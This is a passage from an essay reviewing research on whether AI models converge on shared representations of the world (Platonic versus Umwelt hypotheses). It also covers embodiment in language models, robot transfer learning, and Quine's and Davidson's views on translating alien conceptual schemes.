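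Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap exists because image and text models organise fine detail differently, though each type represents it consistently. RSA between images and text fell from 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three directions in which representations vary most, to 0.55 when they included all directions. Pairs of models of the same type showed no such fall.

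This is good evidence that the models organise information differently, though it doesn't fully rule out that they have access to different information. Five hundred words may still leave out textures and shapes that are easy to see and hard to describe. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing this by turning a picture into text and back and checking what is lost. The pattern of coarse agreement and fine disagreement also doesn't hold completely. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between images and text reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, a larger share than for the full ordering.

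They found much the same with sound and video, in collections of 100,000 items. As the collection grew, language models agreed less with an audio model and a video model when the number of neighbours compared was fixed, but agreement held steady when the comparison used the closest 1% of items. Better language models aligned slightly better with the video model but no better with the audio model, perhaps because the audio captions were very short.

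### Whether better models still align better

The trend in agreement matters more to the Platonic hypothesis than the current level, since a low score might only mean that convergence is at an early stage. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the original test on 55 language models, including many released since 2024. The old trend partly continued on measures close to what language models are trained to do, such as predicting text, but levelled off on tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing the newer models' average for each one.

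The language models may have outgrown the vision models used for comparison. Koepke and colleagues kept the vision side fixed, although they saw the same levelling-off with four sizes of the vision model DINOv2. They left the effect of improving both sides together to future work. In the collection of a million pictures, the advantage of better language models vanished when the comparison used ten neighbours and returned when it used the closest 1%. So agreement had improved with capability only for broad similarity.

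In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues also complicate the Aristotelian hypothesis. They argue that earlier comparisons confused the question of whether agreement is local or global with the question of whether it concerns which items are related or how far apart they are. To measure global relations without comparing distances, they connect all the items in each model by the network of links with the smallest total length, called a *minimum spanning tree*, and count the links that two models share.

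After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of vision and language models showed significant agreement on these links, and agreement generally rose with capability. You and colleagues then gave a shared link less credit the more the models disagreed about its length. If two lengths differ by 10%, their mildest setting keeps about 91% of the credit and the next keeps about 39%. Overall agreement fell to about 85% of its original level under the first setting and to between 35% and 39% under the second, for both nearest neighbours and spanning links. This fall is partly built into the measure, but the advantage of larger models also faded as the measure required distances to match more closely, which is more telling.

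This suggests that networks share more than local neighbourhoods, but how much more is unclear. A minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so the measure is partly local. The study by You and colleagues also used the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so its result doesn't count against the finding that agreement on close neighbours largely disappears in a collection of millions.

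Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing these disagreements openly with them. The 2024 paper had anticipated the problem of lossy captions but did not settle whether the resulting cap would matter in practice. The evidence from long descriptions indicates that it does.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

If networks share broad categories but not fine structure, the similarity they do have still needs explaining. In their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, Bosch and colleagues attribute it to overlapping constraints, which for an artificial network include its architecture, training data and objective. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours will pick out different features of an image, and neither is the better model of the world.

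Bosch and colleagues also argue that many differences between systems are systematic and useful, rather than shortfalls as the Platonic hypothesis implies. They cite the Bogong moth, which has visual neurons tuned to work as a star compass, and mantis shrimps, which have sixteen types of photoreceptor where people have three. Such differences also occur between species that evolved in overlapping environments, so the environment alone can't explain them. Among people, experience with reading, cars or Pokémon can produce specialised brain regions, and different viewers see different colours in the same photograph of a dress.

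Artificial networks also differ from people in consistent ways. Most conventionally trained vision networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. Better performance doesn't always make a network more like the human brain.

This evidence bears less directly on the Platonic hypothesis than Bosch and colleagues suggest. Different photoreceptors give access to different information, which Huh and colleagues already accept as a reason for representations not to converge. They also limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, and say that a special-purpose system may use shortcuts detached from reality. A moth's star compass looks like a special-purpose solution of this kind. The differences between people are more relevant, because people have similar senses and many goals, but people also agree a great deal about ordinary objects.

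Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that vary in depth or in their random starting values. Two networks that differ only in their starting values have the same data, objective and architecture, so overlapping constraints can't explain why they diverge. Such differences look more like the noise that the rival account predicts.

Their more serious objection is that the networks researchers compare have nearly all learned from human records. Even the architectures borrow ideas from human vision. The similarity between an image model and a language model might therefore show only that both have learned from the same species. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people and may overlook other kinds of intelligence.

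Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. Their examples are solid obstacles, which very different senses can all detect, and photoreceptors, which evolved independently several times. They explain such cases as constraints that happen to overlap, so the dispute is about how common and how important universal representations are. This explanation makes their hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute, because one can nearly always find a constraint that two aligned systems share.

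### The best answer on behalf of convergence

Defenders of convergence can reply that the hypothesis applies only to capable systems with rich information and many tasks, and that animals and narrow networks don't meet those conditions. Shared human data also can't fully explain the agreement, because some regularities in that data are not human inventions. A photographer chooses to photograph a forest, but light and leaves largely determine which shades of green appear side by side. Philipona's simulated rat recovered the dimensions of space from scrambled signals without photographs or words, though its surroundings were far simpler than ours.

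In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared language models and image classifiers by how their representations affect their output. For each word, they calculated the change in a language model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to output that word. They did the same for each class in an image classifier, then looked for a single rotation that turns one model's set of changes into the other's. They tested 23 language models with 19 classifiers trained on ImageNet pictures without any text. For all 437 pairs, a rotation fitted on some class names also worked on other classes, in both directions. Adding a word's rotated change to a classifier's internal activity raised the odds of the matching class roughly twentyfold.

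This is impressive for models with no training data in common, but the match is loose. The effect was only 20–23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own change, and two-thirds of the rise in the classifier was shared with related classes. The classifiers had also learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people chose and named. Vision models trained on pictures without such labels did not appear to align in this way, although their ordinary representations did. The method may suit those models less well because they have no built-in list of outputs, but the contrast is what we would expect if human categories caused part of the convergence.

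*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers a theoretical defence of the hypothesis. A *JEPA*, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a network that learns by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. The paper proves that such networks end up with the same representation, apart from a rotation, whatever kind of input they use. The proof again assumes one-to-one observations of a single world, though the paper acknowledges that real observations are lossy. It also requires that the networks be trained to treat the same states of the world as belonging together. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) criticises the proof.

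Even if the theorem holds, it supports the Umwelt hypothesis almost as much as the Platonic one. Which states belong together may depend on what a system is for. An animal that eats mushrooms has to separate edible from poisonous ones that look nearly identical, while a robot that only steers around them can treat both as the same obstacle. If the two systems' training differs in this way, the theorem's main condition fails. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that scale alone won't produce a shared representation. They also prove that training on corrupted copies of a single observation makes a network use capacity on details specific to the medium, and they argue that next-word prediction, the usual training method for language models, is training of this kind.

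Defenders of convergence can still claim that capable networks represent the world in broadly similar ways, and that this similarity is not just an artefact of measurement. It remains after correcting for chance, and when the comparison is limited to the closest 1% of 15 million pictures. There is currently little support for the further claim that image and language models are converging on the same fine structure as they improve.

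### Experiments that could separate the two hypotheses

A strong test of whether models converge would use data that people neither selected nor labelled. For example, researchers could train one large network on sonar recordings from a stretch of deep sea and another on chemical readings from the same places, each with many tasks to perform. More comparisons between photographs and captions won't settle the question, because both hypotheses predict some agreement between them. Bosch and colleagues propose looking further from human experience, for example at smell, echolocation, the senses of other species and networks that learn in a body.

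Researchers would then have to compare the networks only on things that both sensors can tell apart, since a low score might otherwise reflect only a difference in what the sensors can detect. They would also need to measure agreement at several neighbourhood sizes, correct for chance, and use pairs of networks with the same sensor as a ceiling. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, agreement between the sonar and chemical networks, including agreement about close neighbours, should rise towards that ceiling as both networks grow. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, much of the gap should remain as the networks grow, but giving them more similar tasks should narrow it. Researchers could test the prediction about tasks by training pairs of networks with the same sensor for different purposes.

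Either side could explain away an unwelcome result. Defenders of convergence could say that the networks were still too small, and Bosch and colleagues could count the shared sea as an overlapping constraint. To prevent this, both would have to say beforehand how much agreement they expect, and at what network size.

Bosch and colleagues predict that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not acquire human representations. Researchers could test a version of this by giving a series of ever larger artificial networks a bee's ultraviolet vision and a bee's tasks, and measuring whether their arrangement of flowers, leaves and obstacles moves closer to that of networks trained on human photographs. The Platonic hypothesis makes no firm prediction about a network with so few tasks, so a fair test would also have to widen the range of tasks step by step. If the two arrangements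 became alike only when the tasks did, that would favour the Umwelt hypothesis. If they became alike once there were many tasks, even though these were all still a bee's, that would support the Platonic hypothesis in a way that tests using photographs and captions can't.

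## Robots, models without bodies, and systems that learn from their own experience

Researchers would have to build new networks to test whether a bee with more brain capacity would come to see the world as we do, but existing AI systems already differ from people in their bodies and experience. Language models have no bodies and learn about them from text and images. Robots have bodies, usually not much like ours, and a single network can now control several different robot bodies. Other systems learn mostly from the results of their own actions, so they depend less on human records.

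### What language models know about having a body

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four language models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features and compared their ratings with those of thousands of people. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, don't refer directly to a sense or a movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concern the body parts people act with. For "flower", one question was how much people experience it by smelling, and another was how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

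People disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Features | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
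| Sensory | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Motor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 matched people on any sensory or motor feature. Xu and colleagues also compared how the models and people arranged the words, for example whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The arrangements from OpenAI's two models matched people's almost as closely on sensory features as on non-sensorimotor ones, but much less closely on motor features. Google's two models did about equally badly on sensory and motor features.

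Training on images may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of how easily people can picture something correlated with human ratings at 0.26, and GPT-4's at 0.91. The role of image training remains uncertain because the companies have published little about how these models differ, and Gemini also learned from images but did not match people on any sensory feature.

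*Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that showing grounding matters requires a measurable difference between grounded and ungrounded models of the same concepts. Xu and colleagues compare language models with people, who differ from them in much more than having a body. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 is closer to a fair comparison, but it tests only the effect of pictures, not the effect of movement.

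Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be weak either because people seldom describe their movements or because knowledge of movement depends on making them. The first explanation resembles Ostarek's objection about colour, that people rarely mention what everyone can see. If it is correct, training on more text that describes movement should help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on a sample of human ratings substantially improved their other sensorimotor ratings. This fits the first explanation, but the models may only have learned how people use the rating scale.

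A model without a torso can answer the torso question only by predicting what people would say. A low score therefore shows that the model has learned too little about human experience, not that it divides up the world differently.

### Knowing when asked, and bringing it up unasked

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) separate what a model knows about concepts from what it does with them. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 words. The researchers classified the answers as sensorimotor, emotional, social or purely verbal, and measured whether models and people gave each type of answer for the same words.

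The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. In a second experiment, with other words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They were also more like one another than like people, and larger models did no better.

Chlapanis and colleagues got a different result when they named the dimensions and asked models for ratings. On 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, including touch, self-motion and emotion, the best model scored 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. They also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions. Strengthening such a feature made the model list more properties of the matching kind.

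The difference seems to lie more in how the models organise information than in what they can access. They have much of the information, but a word like "justice" doesn't lead them to it the way it does for people. I would be cautious about concluding more than this, because what a model lists also depends on how its developers trained it to answer questions. A model that has learned to sound like a helpful reference work might leave out feelings for that reason alone.

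### The missing internal body

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Neuron* in 2026), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues argue that AI lacks *internal embodiment*, which engineers have mostly ignored. An agent with internal embodiment keeps track of its own internal state, as animals do with hunger and temperature, and acts to keep that state within bounds. *External embodiment* is interaction with the outside world. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* presents the lack of internal embodiment as a safety problem, since a system whose mistakes have no internal consequences has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident ones.

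The paper illustrates the gap with a *point-light display*, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of an otherwise invisible person. Gemini 2.0 misidentified a still image of an upright figure as a constellation, while two later variants did much better. When the researchers turned the image 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with it.

One still image is weak evidence, and an odd way to test the perception of movement. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) notes that even people see only meaningless dots when a walking figure made of dots stops moving. Kadambi and colleagues used a figure with outstretched limbs, which people can recognise without motion, but this makes it a test of shape recognition.

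The same group then ran a larger test with moving figures, reported in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025). They showed six models 228 displays of people doing things such as dancing, sweeping and shaking hands, and gave three possible answers for each. On figures acting alone, the models chose correctly between 29% and 46% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. Two people scored about 93%. But the models saw only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels, which at 30 frames a second would be about a quarter of a second of movement. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that so few frames may not contain enough information.

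Models are also bad at producing such figures. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* had 53 models generate animations of moving dots, and over 90% failed to produce a basic human form.

Newer models still have trouble with bodies in ordinary video, although they do better than chance. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on 1,632 multiple-choice questions about video from cameras that people wore while doing everyday things, such as which hand opened the jar or how many times the wearer stirred. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 50.0% correctly, and the best closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 47.0%. Five people averaged 68.5%. The researchers had already removed nearly half of the original questions because at least two of four models could answer them without the video.

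People beat the best model by 45 points at counting repetitions. They had no real advantage when the relevant body part was often out of view, and the best model beat them by 10 points at predicting what the wearer would do next. If people understood these videos by simulating the movements in their own bodies, one might expect their advantage to be largest where they had to infer what the camera didn't show. The results suggest instead that models are bad at following small changes over time. Giving the models more than 16 frames hardly helped, so the number of frames isn't the whole problem.

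Tashkovska and colleagues attribute the poor results of models specialised for first-person video to training that focuses on actions and objects and neglects posture. Training a model on video together with recordings of body motion improved it modestly, but a system can have this kind of information about bodies without having a body itself.

None of these tests measures the effect of internal embodiment. Kadambi and colleagues do cite simulated agents that helped each other only when the researchers coupled their internal states. But coupling makes one agent's need part of the other's, so the helping is unsurprising. Kadambi and colleagues propose testing whether a model can keep simulated energy or temperature stable while it works on something else. Until someone does this, the claim that internal states would make AI understand us better is a conjecture.

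Internal states might even widen the gap. UCLA Health says that these states needn't copy human biology and could track things like uncertainty and processing load. A hot room and a difficult calculation would have the same effect on a robot that has to keep its processor cool, so the robot might benefit from putting them in one category. A person would understand the reason for the category but would probably never think of using it.

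### One network for many robots

A network that controls a robot typically takes in camera images and an instruction, then outputs motor commands. Commands for one robot generally don't work on another with different joints. Engineers deal with this in two ways, and many systems combine them.

Researchers can train one network to control different robots by giving them all a *shared action format*. The network then outputs three numbers for shifting the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. Moving the gripper two centimetres to the left takes different joint movements on an arm with six joints than on one with seven, but each robot's software works these out. Robots that don't fit the format need a longer list of numbers. The company Physical Intelligence gave its π0 model (2024) a list of 18, enough for the most complicated robot in its data, and filled the unused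 places with zeros for the others.

Robots with different bodies can share one large network by using *body-specific adapters*. A small network for each robot translates its camera images and joint readings into a common internal code. The shared network processes this code, and another small network turns the result into commands for that robot. A new robot needs new adapters but can keep the shared network. *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind.

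The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) showed that experience can carry over between robots. It pooled over a million recordings of 22 robots from 21 institutions. In laboratories with little data of their own, a network trained on pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than each laboratory's own method. A larger network, RT-2-X, controlled a Google robot in tasks that appeared only in another robot's recordings. It succeeded in about 76% of attempts, compared with 27% for a version trained without the pooled data. When the researchers left out only the other robot's recordings, success fell to 43%, which means that much of the gain came from recordings of a robot with a different body.

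Later systems work with more varied bodies. Kadambi and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics works with both a two-armed tabletop robot, ALOHA 2, and a humanoid, Apollo. In its report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025), Google DeepMind describes tasks that one robot could do although only another had practised them.

A robot's training data can include people as another kind of body. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Physical Intelligence in which people wore cameras while doing household tasks. The researchers treated the positions of the people's hands as if they were a robot's actions, and tested the robot in situations that only the human recordings had covered. Adding these recordings roughly doubled the robot's performance, but they helped little unless the network had first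 trained on a wide variety of scenes, tasks and robots.

### A shared world model or a shared format

These results could mean that robots with different bodies come to share a world model, or only that engineers have hidden the differences between the bodies. A network that only outputs commands like "two centimetres left" doesn't need to account for how many joints the robot has.

The format can't be the whole explanation. In the Open X-Embodiment data, the same seven numbers could move two robots differently because the project didn't align their coordinate systems, so the network had to take account of which robot it was controlling. The human recordings are better evidence. Kareer and colleagues used the same format throughout, yet transfer appeared only after varied training. As the training became more varied, the network's internal activity for human and robot recordings also overlapped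 more. The network had learned something that made the two alike and that the engineers hadn't written into the format.

It is much less clear that this something is the structure of the world rather than of human tasks. The robots mostly have cameras and grippers and work on tables and in kitchens. People choose the tasks, describe them in words and often steer the robots by remote control to produce the training examples. Many of the networks also start from models already trained on human text and images. All of this pushes the robots toward human categories, whatever their bodies are like. Roberto the lawnmower, with its collision sensor and boundary wire, would be a harder case than any of these.

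Transfer also doesn't require a shared ontology. A cup tips over if someone pushes it near the rim, whether with a hand or a gripper, so a network that predicts how objects respond can carry this knowledge from one body to another. *MolmoMotion* (2026) applies this idea in a model that takes video, a set of points on an object and a description of an action, and predicts where the points will move in three dimensions. The predictions don't include joints or grippers, and training on this task helped with planning for robots. Two robots could make the same predictions about how the points on a cup will move even if one sorted cups by shape and the other by how easily they slip.

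A convincing test would remove the human contribution. Two robots with different sensors, such as a camera and sonar, would each learn by trial and error, using their own joint commands and no demonstrations. If a small adapter fitted on a few tasks then let one robot use what the other had learned about many other tasks, it would be hard to attribute that transfer to a format chosen by engineers.

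### The era of experience

Some researchers expect AI in general to move away from human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that human data is running out in important fields such as mathematics and science, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. A system that imitates people may match them but will struggle to go beyond them. To do so, it needs data that improves as it does, which it gets by acting in the world.

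Silver and Sutton expect four changes:

- Agents will learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations.
- They will act on the world and observe it directly, through software tools or robots, as well as exchanging text with people.
- Their rewards will come from measured results, such as a heart rate or an exam mark, instead of a person's opinion of a proposed action.
- They will plan and reason about the consequences of their actions, possibly in a language of their own.

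Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. They also point out that a system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. They argue that only contact with the world can overturn assumptions that everyone in the training data shares.

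Most of this is a forecast. The clearest evidence comes from games. Kadambi and colleagues say that AlphaZero and MuZero did better by playing against themselves than earlier systems had by learning from people, but they consider extending this to real robots an open problem. Physical Intelligence has since made some progress, reporting in November 2025 that its π*0.6 model roughly halved its failure rate on some difficult tasks by learning from its own attempts and from corrections, though it had started from human demonstrations.

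A system that learns without human examples can still develop concepts like ours. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. This gives the realists some support. But the researchers looked for concepts they already had, so their method could miss others. People had also supplied the board and the rules, whereas the physical world doesn't come already divided into pieces.

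Goals may matter more than a body. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), the neuroscientist Juan Alvaro Gallego suggests that an agent in a digital environment might not need a physical body, but would need goals and a world to interact with. Silver and Sutton's rewards from measured results would supply the goals. Some of their examples, like heart rate and exam marks, matter to people, which should keep an agent's priorities fairly close to ours. An agent rewarded for a chemical plant's output would have much less reason to share our categories, especially if it knew the plant through thousands of pressure and temperature sensors and had never read a description of it.

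### Copying and speed

Software can also gain experience in ways that no animal can. The studies described so far did not measure how this affects world models, so the claims below about that effect are conjecture.

Most of what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, but engineers can copy a trained network exactly, run the copies in different places and train a single network on everything they record. Such a fleet can make distinctions that none of its members can make alone. In the example of the eight objects on a table, if one robot senses only position and another only colour, each begins with two classes, but a network that receives both sets of readings begins with four. The fleet may also have less use for some of our concepts. For example, with a robot on each side of a door, it can see a box that a person on one side would have to remember still exists.

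A software agent may be able to copy its surroundings as well, if it works in a simulation or on a computer system that it can save and restore. It could then run each test on a separate copy when one test rules out another, as with objects that stick to the table after a single push. It would learn combinations of facts that someone with only one copy could never establish. It might also think of an action as something it can try and undo, while people have to treat many actions as final.

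Copying could make AI systems more alike and less like us, because copies of a network begin with the same categories and blind spots. People each divide up the world slightly differently, so one person may notice what the rest overlook.

Speed affects what an agent can tell apart. Uexküll described a snail that tried to climb onto a stick when the stick tapped it four or more times a second, apparently because it could no longer tell the taps from steady contact. Similarly, an instrument that averages its readings over 24 hours can't distinguish day from night. Slow-motion and time-lapse films let people see many of the changes they would otherwise miss, but adopting the categories of an agent that always worked at another speed would be harder. We think of a glacier as a thing and a wave as an event. An agent that took one reading a year might treat the glacier as a flow and have no concept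 of a wave, while one that took a million readings a second might treat a wave much as we treat a hill.

Silver and Sutton point out that progress which depends on physical experience can go no faster than the actions themselves. However quickly an agent computes, it has to wait for a drug trial to finish or a crop to grow. Mathematics, programming and simulation have no such limit, so an agent working in them could gather the equivalent of many human lifetimes of experience before anyone had examined the categories it uses. If experience does drive AI away from human ontologies, it will probably do so first in areas like these.

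## When the concepts of one agent can be translated into those of another

People have to translate an AI system's categories into their own to examine them. Philosophers debated the limits of such translation long before anyone could try it on a machine, usually by imagining a linguist among people who speak an unknown language. Recent mathematical work addresses the narrower question of whether a particular concept can be translated from one world model into another.

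### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when speakers agree. Even if they agree in exactly the situations where the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?", the word might still apply to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, to parts still attached to one, or to one scattered object made up of all rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of one.

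The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which local phrase means "is the same as". If that phrase means "is a stage of the same animal as", the speakers' answers fit "rabbit stage" as well as "rabbit". Quine thought the linguist could always adjust the translations of other words in this way, so two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still contradict each other. He thought there was no fact about which manual was right, not even one the linguist could never discover.

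Translators have less of this freedom the more directly a sentence depends on what speakers sense at the time. Simple logical words also leave them little freedom, since they can recognise "not" as the word that turns sentences people accept into sentences they reject. Quine also accepted that peoples can really differ in how they group what they sense. He mentions islanders who reportedly speak of pelicans as their half-brothers and have a short expression that fits either a pelican or a half-brother, while English has none. A sonar robot with one signal for anything that scatters sound diffusely, such as a hedge or a fence, would differ from us in the same way, and we could establish this by testing when it gave the signal.

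An agent with a different body is harder for the linguist to translate. Quine pointed out that the linguist settles on "rabbit" by assuming the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. That assumption is reasonable for people, but less so for a system that compares one satellite picture a day and may keep a separate record for each.

A translator also has to choose what to match. In 1960 Quine matched sentences by the stimulation that prompts them, such as a pattern of light on the eye, because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. This doesn't work for a sonar robot, which has no eye. Quine later realised that the difficulty arises even between people, since, as he says in *Pursuit of Truth*, the linguist and the speaker share no nerve endings. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed matching the nearest cause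 they share, such as the rabbit itself. Quine found shared situations too vague and relied instead on empathy, with the linguist imagining how things look from where the speaker is standing. People are very good at this even if they know nothing about how eyes work, but they are unlikely to be as good at imagining how things seem from the position of a network of seismometers. Quine's practical test still applies, however. He judged a translation manual by how smoothly conversation and negotiation go when people use it, and called manuals better or worse rather than right or wrong.

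Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, notes that philosophers, especially Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, have offered counterexamples to Quine's claim. Even if Quine is right, it may not matter much in practice. If two translation manuals both fit everything an AI would ever say, neither can leave us surprised in conversation with it. The practical danger is a manual that has fitted everything so far but fails later. This is ordinary uncertainty, which more testing can reduce.

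### Whether an untranslatable scheme makes sense

While Quine's linguist can translate a language in too many ways, Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, considers whether a language could be impossible to translate. People who believe in such languages usually say that these languages organise the world differently from ours or fit the evidence in their own way. Davidson replies that organising a closet means arranging the things in it. Similarly, two languages that organise the same world must pick out many of the same things, so much of each can be translated into the other. He also argues that a set of beliefs that fits all possible evidence is true. A completely alien conceptual scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable.

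Davidson argues that we can't make sense of a language whose sentences are largely true but can't be translated into ours. He relies on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of that statement translates the German sentence quoted in the first. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth in another language independently of translation.

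Intermediaries don't solve the problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us it is translating Plutonian, which we can't understand at all. Davidson says we should then wonder whether we translated the Saturnian correctly. People who used one AI to interpret another would have the same reason for doubt.

Davidson thinks we can make sense of partial failures of translation, but only when most of the translation succeeds. He imagines a friend who sees a ketch sail by and calls it a "yawl", a similar kind of boat. If the friend had a good view, he probably uses the word differently from us and hasn't misidentified the boat. We can reason like this only if we assume that most of his beliefs are true, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Davidson adds that no general principle settles whether such a difference lies in someone's beliefs or in their concepts.

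We would face the same choice if Roberto the lawnmower displayed "lawn clear" while driving over fallen apples. We could call the message false, or we could translate "clear" as "nothing has triggered the collision sensor". The principle of charity supports the second option, because it makes most of the mower's messages true. The owner would still need to know that translation before relying on the display.

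If Davidson is right, nobody could have good grounds for claiming that an AI describes a world made up entirely of objects people can't understand, because we would have to understand much of what it said to recognise that it was describing anything. Davidson accepts smaller gaps, such as simple words in one language that have no match in another. He also rejects the conclusion that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same.

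*Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* contrasts Davidson, who thinks that giving up conceptual schemes supports realism, with Richard Rorty, who thinks that giving up the notion of representation lets us move beyond both realism and anti-realism. It also finds Hilary Putnam's "internal realism" largely unsatisfactory because it still depends on the idea of a scheme.

When applied to AI, Davidson's argument may be weakest where it identifies conceptual schemes with languages. A system that runs a chemical plant well is tracking something real, even if it never describes anything. The engineers might have no idea what some of its internal variables stand for. Davidson could reply that they recognise its success in human terms, such as pressures and yields, so this is another partial failure of translation against a background of shared concepts. That seems correct, but the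 engineers might most need to understand the variables they can't translate.

### The talking lion and the agent without a body

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he describes travellers who have mastered a strange country's language but still can't make sense of its people. On a common reading, he means that to understand people's words, we must share some of the activities in which they use them, as well as know their definitions. Wittgenstein called this shared background a *form of life*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that we could understand a talking lion perfectly well, but that it would tell us little about ordinary lions, because language would have made its mind so different from theirs.

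We also share more with lions than the remark suggests, including hunger, tiredness and the risk of injury. A chatbot, by contrast, produces fluent English but has no body that gets hungry or tired.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan applies Wittgenstein's later philosophy to such cases, mainly to words like "conscious" and "aware". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) argues that these words get their meaning only from what is public, namely behaviour and the mechanisms behind it. People use them in a shared world, where they can look at the same object or hand it to each other. He says that before asking whether a strange entity is conscious, we should ask whether we could "engineer an encounter" with it, that is, get into a position to interact with it and discern its purposes.

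People can meet an octopus by diving, but Shanahan also gives a harder example, in which someone finds a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are a computation that simulates a world of objects with an agent acting in it. Engineers then work out how to insert an object into the simulated world and control it from outside, so they can meet the agent, put things in its way and see what it does. Shanahan admits to playing down the likely differences, for example by assuming that aliens would operate at roughly our speed.

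If an entity's behaviour remained unintelligible despite every effort to understand it, Shanahan would say that words for consciousness don't apply to it. He calls this the "void of inscrutability" and denies that it hides a fact we can't reach. He is arguing against Nagel, who used the bat to suggest that some facts about experience lie beyond human language, and against David Chalmers, who defends the possibility of beings that think but have never sensed anything. They could reply that a word we have no use for might still describe something. But Shanahan's argument covers only words for consciousness. We could still measure an inscrutable entity's temperature, and perhaps translate its word for temperature.

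By Shanahan's standard, we can have an encounter with a robot but not with a chatbot that only exchanges text. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) considers what would happen to familiar words if people applied them to such chatbots anyway. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and an operator can pause it between any two tokens for any length of time without changing what comes next. A model without a clock cannot detect an hour-long pause that a person would notice.

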